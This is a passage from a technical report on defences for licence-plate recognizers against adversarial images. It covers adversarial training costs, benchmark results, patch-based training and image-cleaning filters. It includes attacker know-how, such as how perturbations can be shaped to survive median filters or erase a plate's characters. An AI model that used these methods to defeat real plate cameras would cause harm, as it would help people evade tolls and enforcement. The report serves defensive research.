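With ten search steps, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. The usual estimate is therefore that adversarial training takes eleven times as much computation.

Forward and backward passes take different amounts of computation, so Bartoldson and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead of passes. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a backward pass that computes gradients for both pixels and weights takes about two, so an ordinary update takes three. The search needs gradients only for the pixels, so its backward pass takes about one. Ten search steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, therefore take 20 units. The loss they use, TRADES, balances accuracy on clean and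 perturbed images. It adds one unit during the search and raises the final update to six, for a total of 27 units, or nine times an ordinary update. With the plain loss, the total is 23 units, a little under eight times an ordinary update.

Adversarial training is probably practical for a plate recognizer. HyperLPR's crop has 6,400 pixels, about six times as many as a CIFAR-10 image but only about an eighth as many as the crops commonly used for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A training run that normally takes one day would take eight to eleven days. The vendor would have to repeat this longer training whenever a new plate format requires retraining. Reading a plate takes no more computation than before if the network's size stays the same, which is an advantage over defences that process every image first.

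Robust networks tend to be large, which could be a problem for a camera with a small processor. However, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same predicted loss.

Some versions of adversarial training need less compute, but some of these fail when the attack noise is larger. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several on CIFAR-10 at four noise magnitudes. At the smallest, free adversarial training kept 40.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.95% for ten-step training. At the two largest, its accuracy was zero, while ten-step training kept 22.29% and 11.48%. The paper's own method avoids this failure, and on CIFAR-100 it comes within about one percentage point of ten-step training at all four magnitudes.

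### Three things that are easily confused with it

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Researchers use such networks to make synthetic plates when they have few real ones. The larger training set may help with rare characters or bad lighting, but making it doesn't involve adversarial training's search for images that the recognizer misreads. Adversarial training can also use generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions of generated images and ran the PGD search on them.

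A plate recognizer from 2019 is called a "shared adversarial training network". The name most likely refers to networks trained against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, and is not evidence that the recognizer resists attacks. The recognizer would count as a defence in the sense used here only if its training searched for perturbations within a budget, and it would still need testing under attack.

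In practice, the method closest to adversarial training is random augmentation, which alters training images with random noise, blur, rotation or spots but doesn't search for the worst alteration. Searching can make the effect of an alteration much larger. For example, suppose a score adds up the 6,400 pixels of a crop with weights of equal size. If every pixel changes by eight grey levels in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √6400 = 80 times the effect of one pixel. If a search chooses the directions so that every change moves the score the same way, the score shifts by 6,400 times the effect of one pixel, which is 80 times as much.

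Zha and colleagues saw the same contrast on HyperLPR between random spots of light and spots found by search. Training on random spots would therefore mostly use images that the recognizer already reads correctly.

Random augmentation is still useful against bad weather. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage, RobustBench lists 73.46% accuracy for an ordinary network and 89.09% for one trained with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image. A vendor may want adversarial training as well as random augmentation, because they address different problems.

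### Results on standard benchmarks

RobustBench is the best guide to what adversarial training achieves. It measures robust accuracy mainly with AutoAttack and accepts only defences that this attack can test fairly. An entry may not use randomness, run an optimization while classifying, or have gradients that are generally zero. These rules exclude most of the tricks that made earlier defences look strong. The table gives the leading entries by robust accuracy as of May 2026.

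| Images | Largest change per pixel | Best entry: clean accuracy | Best entry: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: clean accuracy | Ordinary network: robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels | 75.22% | 42.66% | None listed | None listed |
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

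The ordinary ImageNet network is an older and smaller design, so its lower clean accuracy doesn't mean that adversarial training improved the other one.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily but slowly. A late 2020 version of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists the network from the 2017 paper at 44.04% and the best entry at 65.87%. By 2023 the best was 71.07%, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. *VanillaBench*, which compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones in July 2026, reports no entry newer than 2024.

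*VanillaBench* ranks a different network first, a 2024 model called MeanSparse, with 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists the same network at 73.10%, and its figures for three other MeanSparse networks are also 2.5 to 3.2 points lower. A likely explanation is that *VanillaBench* used the AutoAttack results, while Croce and colleagues aim to list in RobustBench the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. If so, a better attack has already lowered these upper bounds on robust accuracy.

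For other networks, AutoAttack seems harder to improve on. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an independently designed attack matched AutoAttack's performance on leading RobustBench entries.

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, the number of images and image quality. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current at the time. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the actual training runs and assume that training methods don't improve.

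The limit seems to come partly from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 perturbed images that their best network had misclassified, and GPT-4 classified them as well. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people had built the network, so the panel was small and had a stake in the result, but it is plausible that perturbations could have this effect on photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels.

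Plates may be easier to defend because their characters are designed to be distinct and contrast strongly with the background. A change of eight grey levels is therefore unlikely to make a person mistake one character for another. The benchmark figures don't measure how much this helps, because they come from classifiers that assign one label to a photograph. The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues also leaves out text recognition, covering image classification and object detection instead.

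Recent methods have brought moderate gains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to networks that undergo adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised a small network's accuracy by 4.99 points on the paper's combined measure of several attacks. Clean accuracy fell modestly, which the paper describes as a common trade-off.

### Why clean accuracy falls

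A network can use any pattern that helps it classify the training images, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Suppose a recognizer can tell B from 8 in two ways. It can use the shape of the left edge, which is easy to see except on the 5% of plates where dirt hides it. It can also use the character's average brightness, which differs by six grey levels between B and 8 and gives the right answer on 99% of plates.

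Ordinary training makes the recognizer rely on brightness, which gives 99% clean accuracy. But an attacker who can change every pixel by eight levels can reverse the brightness difference on every plate, so robust accuracy is zero. Adversarial training makes the recognizer rely on the edge instead. Robust accuracy could then reach 95%, but clean accuracy falls from 99% to 95% because the recognizer no longer uses brightness, which is a reliable cue when nobody has tampered with the image.

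How much accuracy real networks lose depends on the comparison. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network listed there, but it is much larger and was trained on far more images. *VanillaBench* compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and finds an average loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 13.96 points, while the other two hardly change. The averages also include many old networks, and robust CIFAR-10 networks have improved, from a mean clean accuracy of 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 93.16% for those published in 2023.

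Accuracy falls more for whole plates than for single characters. If errors are independent, a drop in per-character accuracy from 99.5% to 99.0% lowers the share of seven-character plates read correctly from 96.6% to 93.2%.

A road camera reads mostly unaltered plates, so it pays this price on nearly every vehicle and benefits only when someone attacks. Let g be the clean accuracy lost, r the robust accuracy gained and q the share of vehicles with perturbed plates. Adversarial training reduces the total number of misreadings only if q · r > (1 − q) · g, which means

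q > g / (g + r).

The threshold is about 1.5% of vehicles using the figures for the best CIFAR-10 entry (g = 1.1, r = 73.7 points), and about 12% using the averages from *VanillaBench* (g = 7.59, r = 53.44). These figures come from photographs and can only illustrate the calculation, but few roads are likely to have one attacker in every eight vehicles.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an operator considers a successful evasion ten times as bad as an ordinary misreading, the 12% threshold drops to about 1.4%. But some of the additional misreadings would lead to a bill or a fine for an innocent driver, which an operator might consider worse than a lost toll.

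Bad weather can add to the loss of accuracy. In a RobustBench example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks from 2019 and 2020 classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across all the types of image damage in that collection. Fog is common enough on roads that a vendor should test for it separately.

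Combining a robust network with an ordinary one recovers some of the accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one such combination has 85.21% accuracy on unaltered images and 38.72% under attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust entry. The combination suits a camera that is rarely attacked, but it requires running more than one network on every plate.

### Protection only within the budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for the perturbations in S, with no guarantee against others. Even within S, the protection is measured by testing, whereas a certificate would prove it. A budget of eight grey levels is about 3% of the range from black to white. On a plate with a background at level 200 and characters at level 50, a mark as dark as the characters changes the background pixels it covers by 150 levels, almost nineteen times the budget. Images with such marks fall outside S, so the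 network is never trained on them.

The mark may still change the image less in total than faint noise does. The marks that Chen and colleagues used covered about 0.4% of the pixels, which would be about 26 pixels on a crop of 160 by 40. Changing each of those by 150 levels adds up to 3,900 levels, whereas changing every pixel in the crop by eight levels adds up to 51,200. Training against faint noise everywhere can leave a recognizer unprepared for a few large changes in one place.

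Raising the budget does not solve the problem, because robust accuracy drops quickly, as it did for ten-step training in the 2025 comparison. The attacker can also erase the plate entirely well before the budget reaches 150 levels. At 75, the attacker could set both the characters and the background of the example plate to level 125, leaving a blank grey rectangle. Faded plates and plates photographed at night can be erased with a smaller budget. If characters and background differ by only 16 levels, a budget of eight is enough, and the model would then be trained to read the string from a blank image.

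Training against marks therefore needs a different S, one that permits large changes but confines them to a small area.

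## Training on marked and masked characters

The simplest way to prepare a recognizer for marks on a plate is to draw marks on its training images. Shrestha, Khakurel and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks*, did this with characters from Nepalese plates and concluded that plate readers could reach "close to 100% resilience". But when they attacked the retrained network, they still succeeded on 22% to 63% of characters, depending on the type of mark. Experiments on faces and traffic signs suggest that training protects better when a search chooses the marks, but mainly against marks like those used in training.

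### Lines and spots on Nepalese plates

With permission from a government vehicle testing centre, Shrestha and colleagues photographed embossed plates from 160 vehicles. They reduced the resolution and cut out 1,057 single characters in 13 classes, the ten digits and the letters A, B and F. They trained a small network on 80% of the images, with random rotation and blur. It classified 99.5% of the other 20% correctly, or about one error in 211 images. The network only classifies characters that other software has already cut out, so it does less than a full recognizer.

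The researchers then added one dark mark to each image: a horizontal line, a vertical line or a round spot. A search tried different positions and sizes, smallest first, until the network misread the character. If a horizontal line filled half the height of the image and the network still read the character correctly, the search stopped and returned the image unaltered.

The network classified 24.06% of the resulting "hard" images correctly. The search had succeeded on about 76% of the characters, so most of the correctly classified images are probably originals that the search returned unaltered after it failed. Many of them show the letter A, which was the hardest character to attack.

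As a defence, the researchers retrained the network on a set of images, half of them clean and half marked with lines or spots of random size and position. The retrained network classified 99.74% of the hard images correctly and made eight errors, six of them on nines, which it read as 0 or 7. Eight errors at that accuracy imply a little over 3,000 hard images, so the set probably contains three versions of each picture, one for each type of mark.

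The paper calls this adversarial training, but this report calls it random augmentation because the marks in the training images were not chosen by searching for ones that cause misreadings.

### The second attack

The 99.74% comes from a fixed test, so it is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues also reran the search on the retrained network. The table gives the search's success rates and, in the last column, the share of seven-character plates on which it would fail for every character, assuming the results for different characters are independent.

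| Type of mark | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining | Plates with no vulnerable character after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal line | 75.6% | 56.09% | 0.3% |
| Vertical line | 75.9% | 21.95% | 18% |
| Round spot | 76.1% | 63.41% | 0.1% |

Retraining helped a lot against vertical lines but only a little against round spots. An attacker can choose the type of mark, so the retrained network's robust accuracy per character, though higher than before, is at most 36.59%, the share of characters that withstood the spots.

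The result is worse for whole plates. With vertical lines, each character withstands the attack with probability 0.7805, so all seven characters would withstand it on only about 18% of plates (0.7805⁷ ≈ 0.18). On the other 82%, a single line on the weakest character would be enough to cause a misreading. The same calculation with 99.74% accuracy would leave 98% of plates unaffected, so the conclusion depends heavily on which test is used.

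Independence is again an approximation. Vulnerability depends on the character, so a plate with several As would probably be misread less often than one with several zeros. A format check would also catch some of the errors. One of the most common misreadings in the first attack was 0 as B, which a plate reader can reject if that position always holds a digit.

A network can get nearly all the old marked images right and still be easy to attack, because random marks cover most of the possibilities but can miss the few that fool it. Fewer than 10,000 different horizontal lines fit on one of these images within the size limit. If ten of them fool the retrained network, training with random lines encounters one of the ten about once in a thousand draws, whereas a search that tries every line always finds one. The hard images needn't include any of the ten, because they were chosen for their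 effect on the old network.

The size limit may make the defence look worse than it is. A line covering half a character could make the character unreadable to people too, and Shrestha and colleagues don't report a legibility check like the one Jiamsuchon and colleagues ran on Thai plates. The marks in the first attack seem to have been much smaller than the limit. Their mean squared error, the average squared change per pixel, was 562 for spots and 859 for vertical lines. If a mark darkens each pixel it covers by 150 levels, the marks cover 2.5% and 3.8% of the image. The paper doesn't give the mean squared error for the second attack. If the search needed much larger marks to fool the retrained network, retraining made the attack harder in a way that the success rates don't measure.

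### A small and familiar set of images

The hard images come from the same 1,057 pictures as the training data, so the retrained network had probably already seen most of these characters, both clean and with random marks. Its 99.74% accuracy shows that it recognizes familiar pictures under new marks, but is weaker evidence of how well it reads plates it has never seen. Front and rear plates of one vehicle also carry the same characters, and the paper doesn't describe keeping each vehicle's images together when splitting the data.

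The second attack may have used very few images. Its three success rates match 23/41, 9/41 and 26/41, which suggests that the number of images was 41 or a multiple of 41, but Shrestha and colleagues don't state it. Two of the three rates before retraining don't match fractions of 41, so the two columns may come from different sets of images. If the second attack used 41 images, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of round spots runs from about 48% to 76%. The apparent improvement against spots could then be mostly chance, but the improvement against vertical lines is too large for that.

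The researchers also gave the hard images to EasyOCR, an open-source text reader, which read 29.2% of them correctly. They take this as evidence of transfer. The evidence would be stronger with EasyOCR's accuracy on the unmarked characters for comparison, because EasyOCR is built for lines of text and may struggle with single embossed characters even when they are unmarked.

### Training against the worst rectangle

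A defender can instead search for the most damaging mark at every training step. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) developed such a method for faces and traffic signs in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They assume the attacker can place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern.

Optimizing a pattern for every possible position would take too long, so the search has two steps. The program first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, typically for 30 to 50 steps. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 10 to 30 positions and tests the grey rectangle only there. Training then follows the min-max objective, with the rectangle as the perturbation.

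For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues used 32-by-32-pixel images and a 7-by-7-pixel rectangle, which covers about 5% of the image. They tested the networks on 40 stop signs with simulated stickers, which were several small rectangles with patterns optimized over 1,000 search steps. The validation set contained 1,148 unaltered signs of 16 types.

| Training | Accuracy on the validation set | Accuracy on stop signs with stickers |
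| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 25% |
| Against faint noise, up to 16 grey levels | 96.95% | 42.5% |
| Against rectangles, full position search | 92.51% | 90.5% |
| Against rectangles, shortlisted positions | 95.82% | 84% |

Training on faint noise helped only a little, as one would expect if protection depends on the perturbation budget. Training on a single rectangle worked far better, and the protection carried over to marks of a somewhat different shape, since the test used several stickers in a fixed arrangement. But the test was small, with 40 signs of one type, and all the stickers were digital.

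If errors are independent, a fall in character accuracy from 98.69% to 92.51% would reduce the share of seven-character plates read correctly from 91% to 58%. With shortlisted positions, the share would be 74%.

In tests on faces, the protection extended to patches somewhat larger than the trained size, then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize ten people, using rectangles that covered about 10% of the image, then attacked it with patches of increasing size. With rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels in training, accuracy was 97.83% against patches covering 10% of the image, 97.18% at 15%, 81.24% at 20% and 24.19% at 25%. A classifier without this training had an accuracy of 41.21% at 10%. A vendor would therefore have to choose the largest mark to defend against before training.

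The method should be computationally practical for a plate recognizer. On a crop of 160 by 40 pixels, moving the rectangle two pixels at a time gives at most 1,600 positions, and shortlisting reduces the number that need a full test. A small rectangle also lessens the problem with summing the loss over characters. It can cover only one or two characters, so its effect is less likely to be spread across the plate without causing an error.

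### Random patches compared with searched ones

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, compared training on random marks with training on marks found by a search, which Shrestha and colleagues did not do. They used CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Their square patches covered 6.25% of the image and had to stay out of its centre so that the object remained recognizable. When training used a search, half the images in each batch were clean, as in the Nepalese study.

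The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the strongest attack, which searched for both the pattern and its position. The researchers repeated this attack from 33 random starting points per image and counted an image as misclassified if any attempt succeeded.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | Traffic signs: clean | Traffic signs: attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
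| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random pattern, random place | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Searched pattern, random starting place | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Searched pattern and place | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training on random patches gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and a little on traffic signs, while training on searched patches gave much more on both. Accuracy on clean images did not fall, unlike in Wu and colleagues' results on signs. Rao and colleagues suggest that images with patches differ so much from clean ones that learning them doesn't interfere with recognizing the clean ones.

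Searching for the pattern mattered more than searching for its location, at least on CIFAR-10. With equal computation, random locations with a longer pattern search gave 64.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.5% for the full search over both pattern and location. On traffic signs, a version of the location search that used less computation gave 89.6%, compared with 80.0% for random locations.

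Weak tests would have hidden much of the difference. The CIFAR-10 network trained on random patches kept 45.3% accuracy against a ten-step attack at random places, but 2.5% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. Even the network trained on searched patterns at random places fell from 83.6% to 42.8%.

These patches can vary more than the marks in the Nepalese study. A search can adjust 192 values in an 8 by 8 colour patch, but only the position and thickness of a plain dark line. Randomly generated training examples can cover the possible lines reasonably well, but are unlikely to include the worst patch patterns. Training on them may therefore help somewhat against mud-like marks but be nearly useless against printed stickers. None of the studies described here tested this on plates.

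### Later tests of rectangle training

Other researchers have tested the rectangle method with mixed results. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) trained networks with it and obtained 90.8% accuracy on stop signs with stickers and 85.9% on faces with adversarial glasses, whose frames had a pattern chosen by a search. These results confirm that the method works against the attacks in the original study, but don't show whether it works against very different ones.

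Li and Ji also point out that the two-step search is flawed, because the best place for a grey rectangle may not be the best place for a patterned one. They trained a second network to produce the pattern and its position together. Classifiers trained against its patches reached 94.6% accuracy on the stop signs and 94.9% on the faces. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, their method kept 53.2% accuracy against patches covering 5% of the image, while rectangle training kept 50.6%. Both had about 62% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.6% for ordinary training.

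In *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), two of the three researchers behind the rectangle method helped to test it on five face recognition networks. Simulated face masks printed with a coarse grid of colours caused errors more than 70% of the time on four of the networks, despite rectangle training. One of those four, VGGFace, still identified over 70% of faces with glasses or stickers. On the fifth network, FaceNet, rectangle training cut the success rate of face masks from 100% to 24%, but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers. Tong and colleagues conclude that a test needs several types of attack and several network designs.

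*Embodied Active Defense* (2024), which introduces a rival method using a movable camera, reports the least favourable result. In its comparison on faces, rectangle training lowered clean accuracy from 88.86% to 79.55%, and attacks that aimed for any false result, using patches that covered 8% of the image, still succeeded 67% to 96% of the time. The comparison probably underrates the original method, because its version of rectangle training used ten search steps of two grey levels each, which can change a pixel by at most 20 levels. Wu and colleagues allowed changes of up to about 127 levels in their face experiments.

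Training against patches has also had a notable success on detectors. In *REAP* (2022), a test collection for patches on traffic signs, an attack with a 10-by-10-inch patch succeeded against an adversarially trained detector only 5.1% of the time. The result surprised the researchers, so they checked whether their attack was too weak, but patches computed on other networks and patches tailored to individual signs also had little effect. The rectangle method was still a standard choice in 2024, when *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* used it as the baseline defence against stickers.

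### What a plate study would need to report

A convincing study of plates would keep all images of the same vehicle, front and rear, together in either the training set or the test set. It would measure how often the recognizer reads the whole plate correctly, before and after retraining, with and without marks. About 460 test plates would be enough to measure a robust accuracy near 95% to within two percentage points.

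The attack budget should specify how much of the plate the attacker may cover and with what, and people should check that they can still read the marked plates. The researchers would train one recognizer on random marks and another on marks found by searching for ones that cause misreadings, using the same plates and a similar amount of computation. They would then run a new attack on each trained recognizer, adding search steps and starting points until the number of misread plates stops rising. Reporting the smallest successful mark on each plate would show whether retraining made attacks harder even where it didn't prevent them.

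Some of the test marks should be larger than those in training or have a different shape. The drop from 81% to 24% on faces and the failure against face masks would both have gone unnoticed if the tests had used only marks like those in training. A study of a complete plate reader would also have to attack the detector.

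## Cleaning the image before it is read

Preprocessing changes the image and leaves the recognizer's weights as they are, so an operator who can't retrain a purchased plate reader may still be able to put a filter in front of the recognizer. If g is the preprocessing step and f the recognizer, the system outputs f(g(x)) for an image x instead of f(x). This helps only if g removes the perturbation and keeps the characters, so every method depends on some difference between the two, such as width, contrast or how common a pattern is on real plates. On a small plate that difference can be slight, and an attacker who knows the method can look for perturbations that don't differ from the characters in that way.

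### What a median filter removes

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a window around it. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, the software sorts nine brightness values and takes the fifth. Suppose a plate has a background at level 200 and characters at level 50, and an attacker darkens a single background pixel to 50. The window around it holds one value of 50 and eight of 200, so the fifth value is 200 and the filter removes the dark pixel. Averaging the nine values would instead leave a faint smudge at level 183.

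| Centre of the window | Dark pixels out of nine | Median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speck of one pixel | 1 | 200 | Vanishes |
| Stroke one pixel wide | 3 | 200 | Vanishes |
| Stroke or scratch two pixels wide | 6 | 50 | Survives |
| Light gap one pixel wide between dark areas | 6 | 50 | Fills in |

The filter therefore erases thin marks and preserves broad ones, whether they are scratches or character strokes. It can also damage a character by closing gaps. If the two holes in a small 8 are only one pixel high, they may fill in and leave a dark block.

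Compact marks have to be slightly larger than scratches to survive the filter. A 2 by 2 pixel square covers at most four pixels of the window, so the filter removes it. A 3 by 3 square loses its corners but leaves a cross of five pixels. The dark marks that Chen and colleagues put on plates would cover about 26 pixels of HyperLPR's crop. If those pixels formed a 5 by 5 square, the filter would remove only its four corners.

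Distance makes it harder to choose a filter. Each character in HyperLPR's crop is just under 23 pixels wide, so a stroke a sixth of that width is nearly four pixels wide and survives filtering. But the software may have enlarged the crop from a camera image of a distant plate, where each character was only six pixels wide and its strokes one pixel wide. Filtering before the enlargement erases those strokes, while filtering afterwards keeps them but also keeps any mark that was originally one pixel wide, because the mark has been enlarged too.

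Faint noise can also pass through the median filter. If all nine pixels in the window become eight grey levels darker, the median does too, so an attacker who knows about the filter can search for perturbations that vary smoothly from pixel to pixel.

### Rounding, compression and filling in

Reducing the colour depth means storing each pixel with fewer possible values. An ordinary greyscale image uses 8 bits per pixel, which gives 256 levels. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, reduced images to 3 bits, which gives eight levels about 36 apart. A pixel with a value of 180 rounds to 182, and still does if a perturbation changes its value by up to 8, so rounding removes the perturbation from that pixel.

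Rounding can also magnify a perturbation. A pixel at level 200 rounds to 182, while one at 201 rounds to 219, so a change of one level becomes a change of about 36. Roughly 44% of the 256 levels lie within eight levels of a boundary where the rounded value changes. Rounding works against faint noise made without regard to these boundaries, but an attacker who knows where they are can turn faint noise into strong noise on many pixels.

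JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to express each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more roughly for the fine ones, so many faint, fine patterns become zero. It is therefore suited to removing perturbations that are fainter and finer than the characters. It does little against marks on the plate, which have strong contrast and, in many systems, have already survived the camera's own compression.

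Inpainting deletes some of the pixels and fills them in from their surroundings. If the software knows where a mark is, it can delete just that area. Otherwise it can delete pixels at random, as Guo and colleagues did with half the pixels in each image. They then searched for a smooth image z that agrees with the remaining pixels of the input x:

min_z ‖K ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

K is 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel deleted, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness (0.03 in Guo and colleagues' experiments). They call the method total variance minimization and expect it to work because perturbations tend to be small and localized.

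Thin character strokes are small and localized too. A stroke one pixel wide has two long edges, just like a stroke five pixels wide, so erasing either reduces the total variation by about the same amount. Erasing the thin one changes only a fifth as many pixels, so minimizing total variation tends to erase thin strokes first. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the method is also slow, because the software has to solve a new optimization problem for every image.

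Deleting only the marked area avoids some of this damage but requires finding the mark first. It also can't recover a stroke that the mark has hidden. If a mark covers the tail of a Q, filling the area smoothly from the background produces an O.

Image quilting replaces the entire image. Guo and colleagues cut a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean photographs and rebuilt each input from the patches that most resembled it. They reasoned that clean patches are unlikely to contain the structures found in perturbations. The rebuilt image only approximates the original, though, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* lists lower accuracy on unaltered images as a drawback.

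### Rebuilding the image with a neural network

A denoising autoencoder is a network trained to recover clean images from copies with added noise. It typically compresses each image into a short list of numbers, which can hold the regularities of plates but not arbitrary noise, and reconstructs the image from that list. The method works best when the perturbation resembles the noise used in training. An attacker with the weights can treat the autoencoder and the recognizer as one network and compute gradients through both. That is often enough to defeat a smooth preprocessing step, according to Athalye and colleagues.

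Diffusion purification uses a more powerful generative model. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise in many small steps, and it can generate images by starting from pure noise. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the input image instead. It adds a moderate amount of noise and then runs the model to remove it. In a common version of the method, the noisy image is

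x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t increases. If t is too small, the perturbation survives. If it is too large, the characters disappear and the model has to invent new ones.

Adding noise isn't enough by itself to protect the recognizer. The effects of random pixel changes on its score mostly cancel across a crop, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation so that its effects add up. On HyperLPR's crop, noise eight times as strong as the perturbation at each pixel might therefore shift the score only a tenth as much. The denoising steps must also remove the perturbation because it looks unlike anything on a real plate, so purification depends on perturbed images being improbable under the generative model.

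### Sharp characters that are wrong

A generative restorer fills in missing detail with plausible detail, which is risky when more than one character is plausible. Suppose a blurred character is an 8 with probability 0.6 and a B with probability 0.4. A restorer that always produces the most probable character outputs a clean 8 and is wrong 40% of the time. A restorer that picks a character at random with these probabilities is wrong 48% of the time, because it outputs a B for 40% of the true 8s and an 8 for 60% of the true Bs.

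In either case the recognizer receives a sharp character and is likely to report high confidence. Without restoration, its confidence might have been low enough to trigger a manual check. A person checking the plate could also be misled if the system shows only the restored image, so the operator should keep the original.

This kind of guessing is less reliable on plates than in ordinary text, where neighbouring letters often show which character is right. On a plate, almost any combination that fits the format is possible. A restoration model trained mainly on one region's plates may also be biased towards characters common there.

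Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, use the term "semantic drift" for the general problem, in which purification changes what the image shows. They expect it particularly when a method designed for faint noise is applied to an image altered by blur, a patch or a distortion. These alterations change pixel values by large amounts, so a purifier that allows for changes of that size can turn the same input into clean images of several different classes.

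### Repairing bad photographs

Cameras produce many poor plate images even without an attacker, and engineers have built networks to repair them. *SNIDER* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to remove noise and straighten the plate at the same time, and reports better results than other methods on two difficult collections of plates. *LP-Diff* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restores plates photographed from far away or with poor cameras. Earlier restorers often learned from artificially degraded images, but Gong and colleagues collected 10,245 real pairs, each matching several badly degraded frames with clear images. They used these to train a diffusion network that combines information across frames. The network outperformed other restoration methods on real degraded plates.

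Weather and camera noise leave plenty for preprocessing to repair. In *Performance of Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems on Distorted Images*, Plavac, Amirshahi and colleagues (2024) tested three plate readers on six collections totalling 20,248 images, to which they added simulated weather and camera noise. HyperLPR read 97.83% of the original Chinese plates correctly on average, but only 79% in the two worst-affected groups at the highest noise level. The accuracy of another reader, ALPR in Unconstrained Scenarios, on one group of Taiwanese plates fell from 87.73% under the mildest simulated frost to 1.96% under the most severe. Simulated rain slightly improved the accuracy of the commercial UltimateALPR-SDK on a few collections, but Plavac and colleagues could not establish why.

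A restorer that recovered all these losses might still give no protection against an attacker. Restorers learn to repair the damage that weather and cameras usually cause, but an attacker searches for damage that the restorer and recognizer together handle badly, however rare it is in nature. HyperLPR held up best of the three readers against simulated weather, though Plavac and colleagues tested it only on the Chinese plates for which it was built, but Zha and colleagues easily fooled it with chosen spots of light.

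Some techniques that help with poor images may preserve an attack. For example, averaging 16 frames cuts camera noise to a quarter because the noise differs from frame to frame. A mark on the plate is the same in every frame, so it stays as dark as before, on a cleaner background.

Restoring the crop also cannot help when the detector has missed the plate. Plavac and colleagues found that when frost or snow made ALPR in Unconstrained Scenarios fail, it mostly returned no reading, which they count as a detection error.

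A few researchers have proposed image cleaning as a defence against attacks on plate readers. *Deep learning adversarial attacks and defenses on license plate recognition system* (Vizcarra, Alhamed and colleagues, 2024) recommends denoising and inpainting because operators can add them to existing systems without much extra computation. The claim about computation is plausible for simple filters but not for diffusion models. The abstract includes no named attack, data set or accuracy figure and doesn't mention adaptive attacks, so it supports the idea's practicality but not its effectiveness. Shen's defence for a plate recognizer, described in *Defense Technology of License Plate Recognition System* (2024), also includes noise reduction.

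### Re-tests of filters and early purifiers

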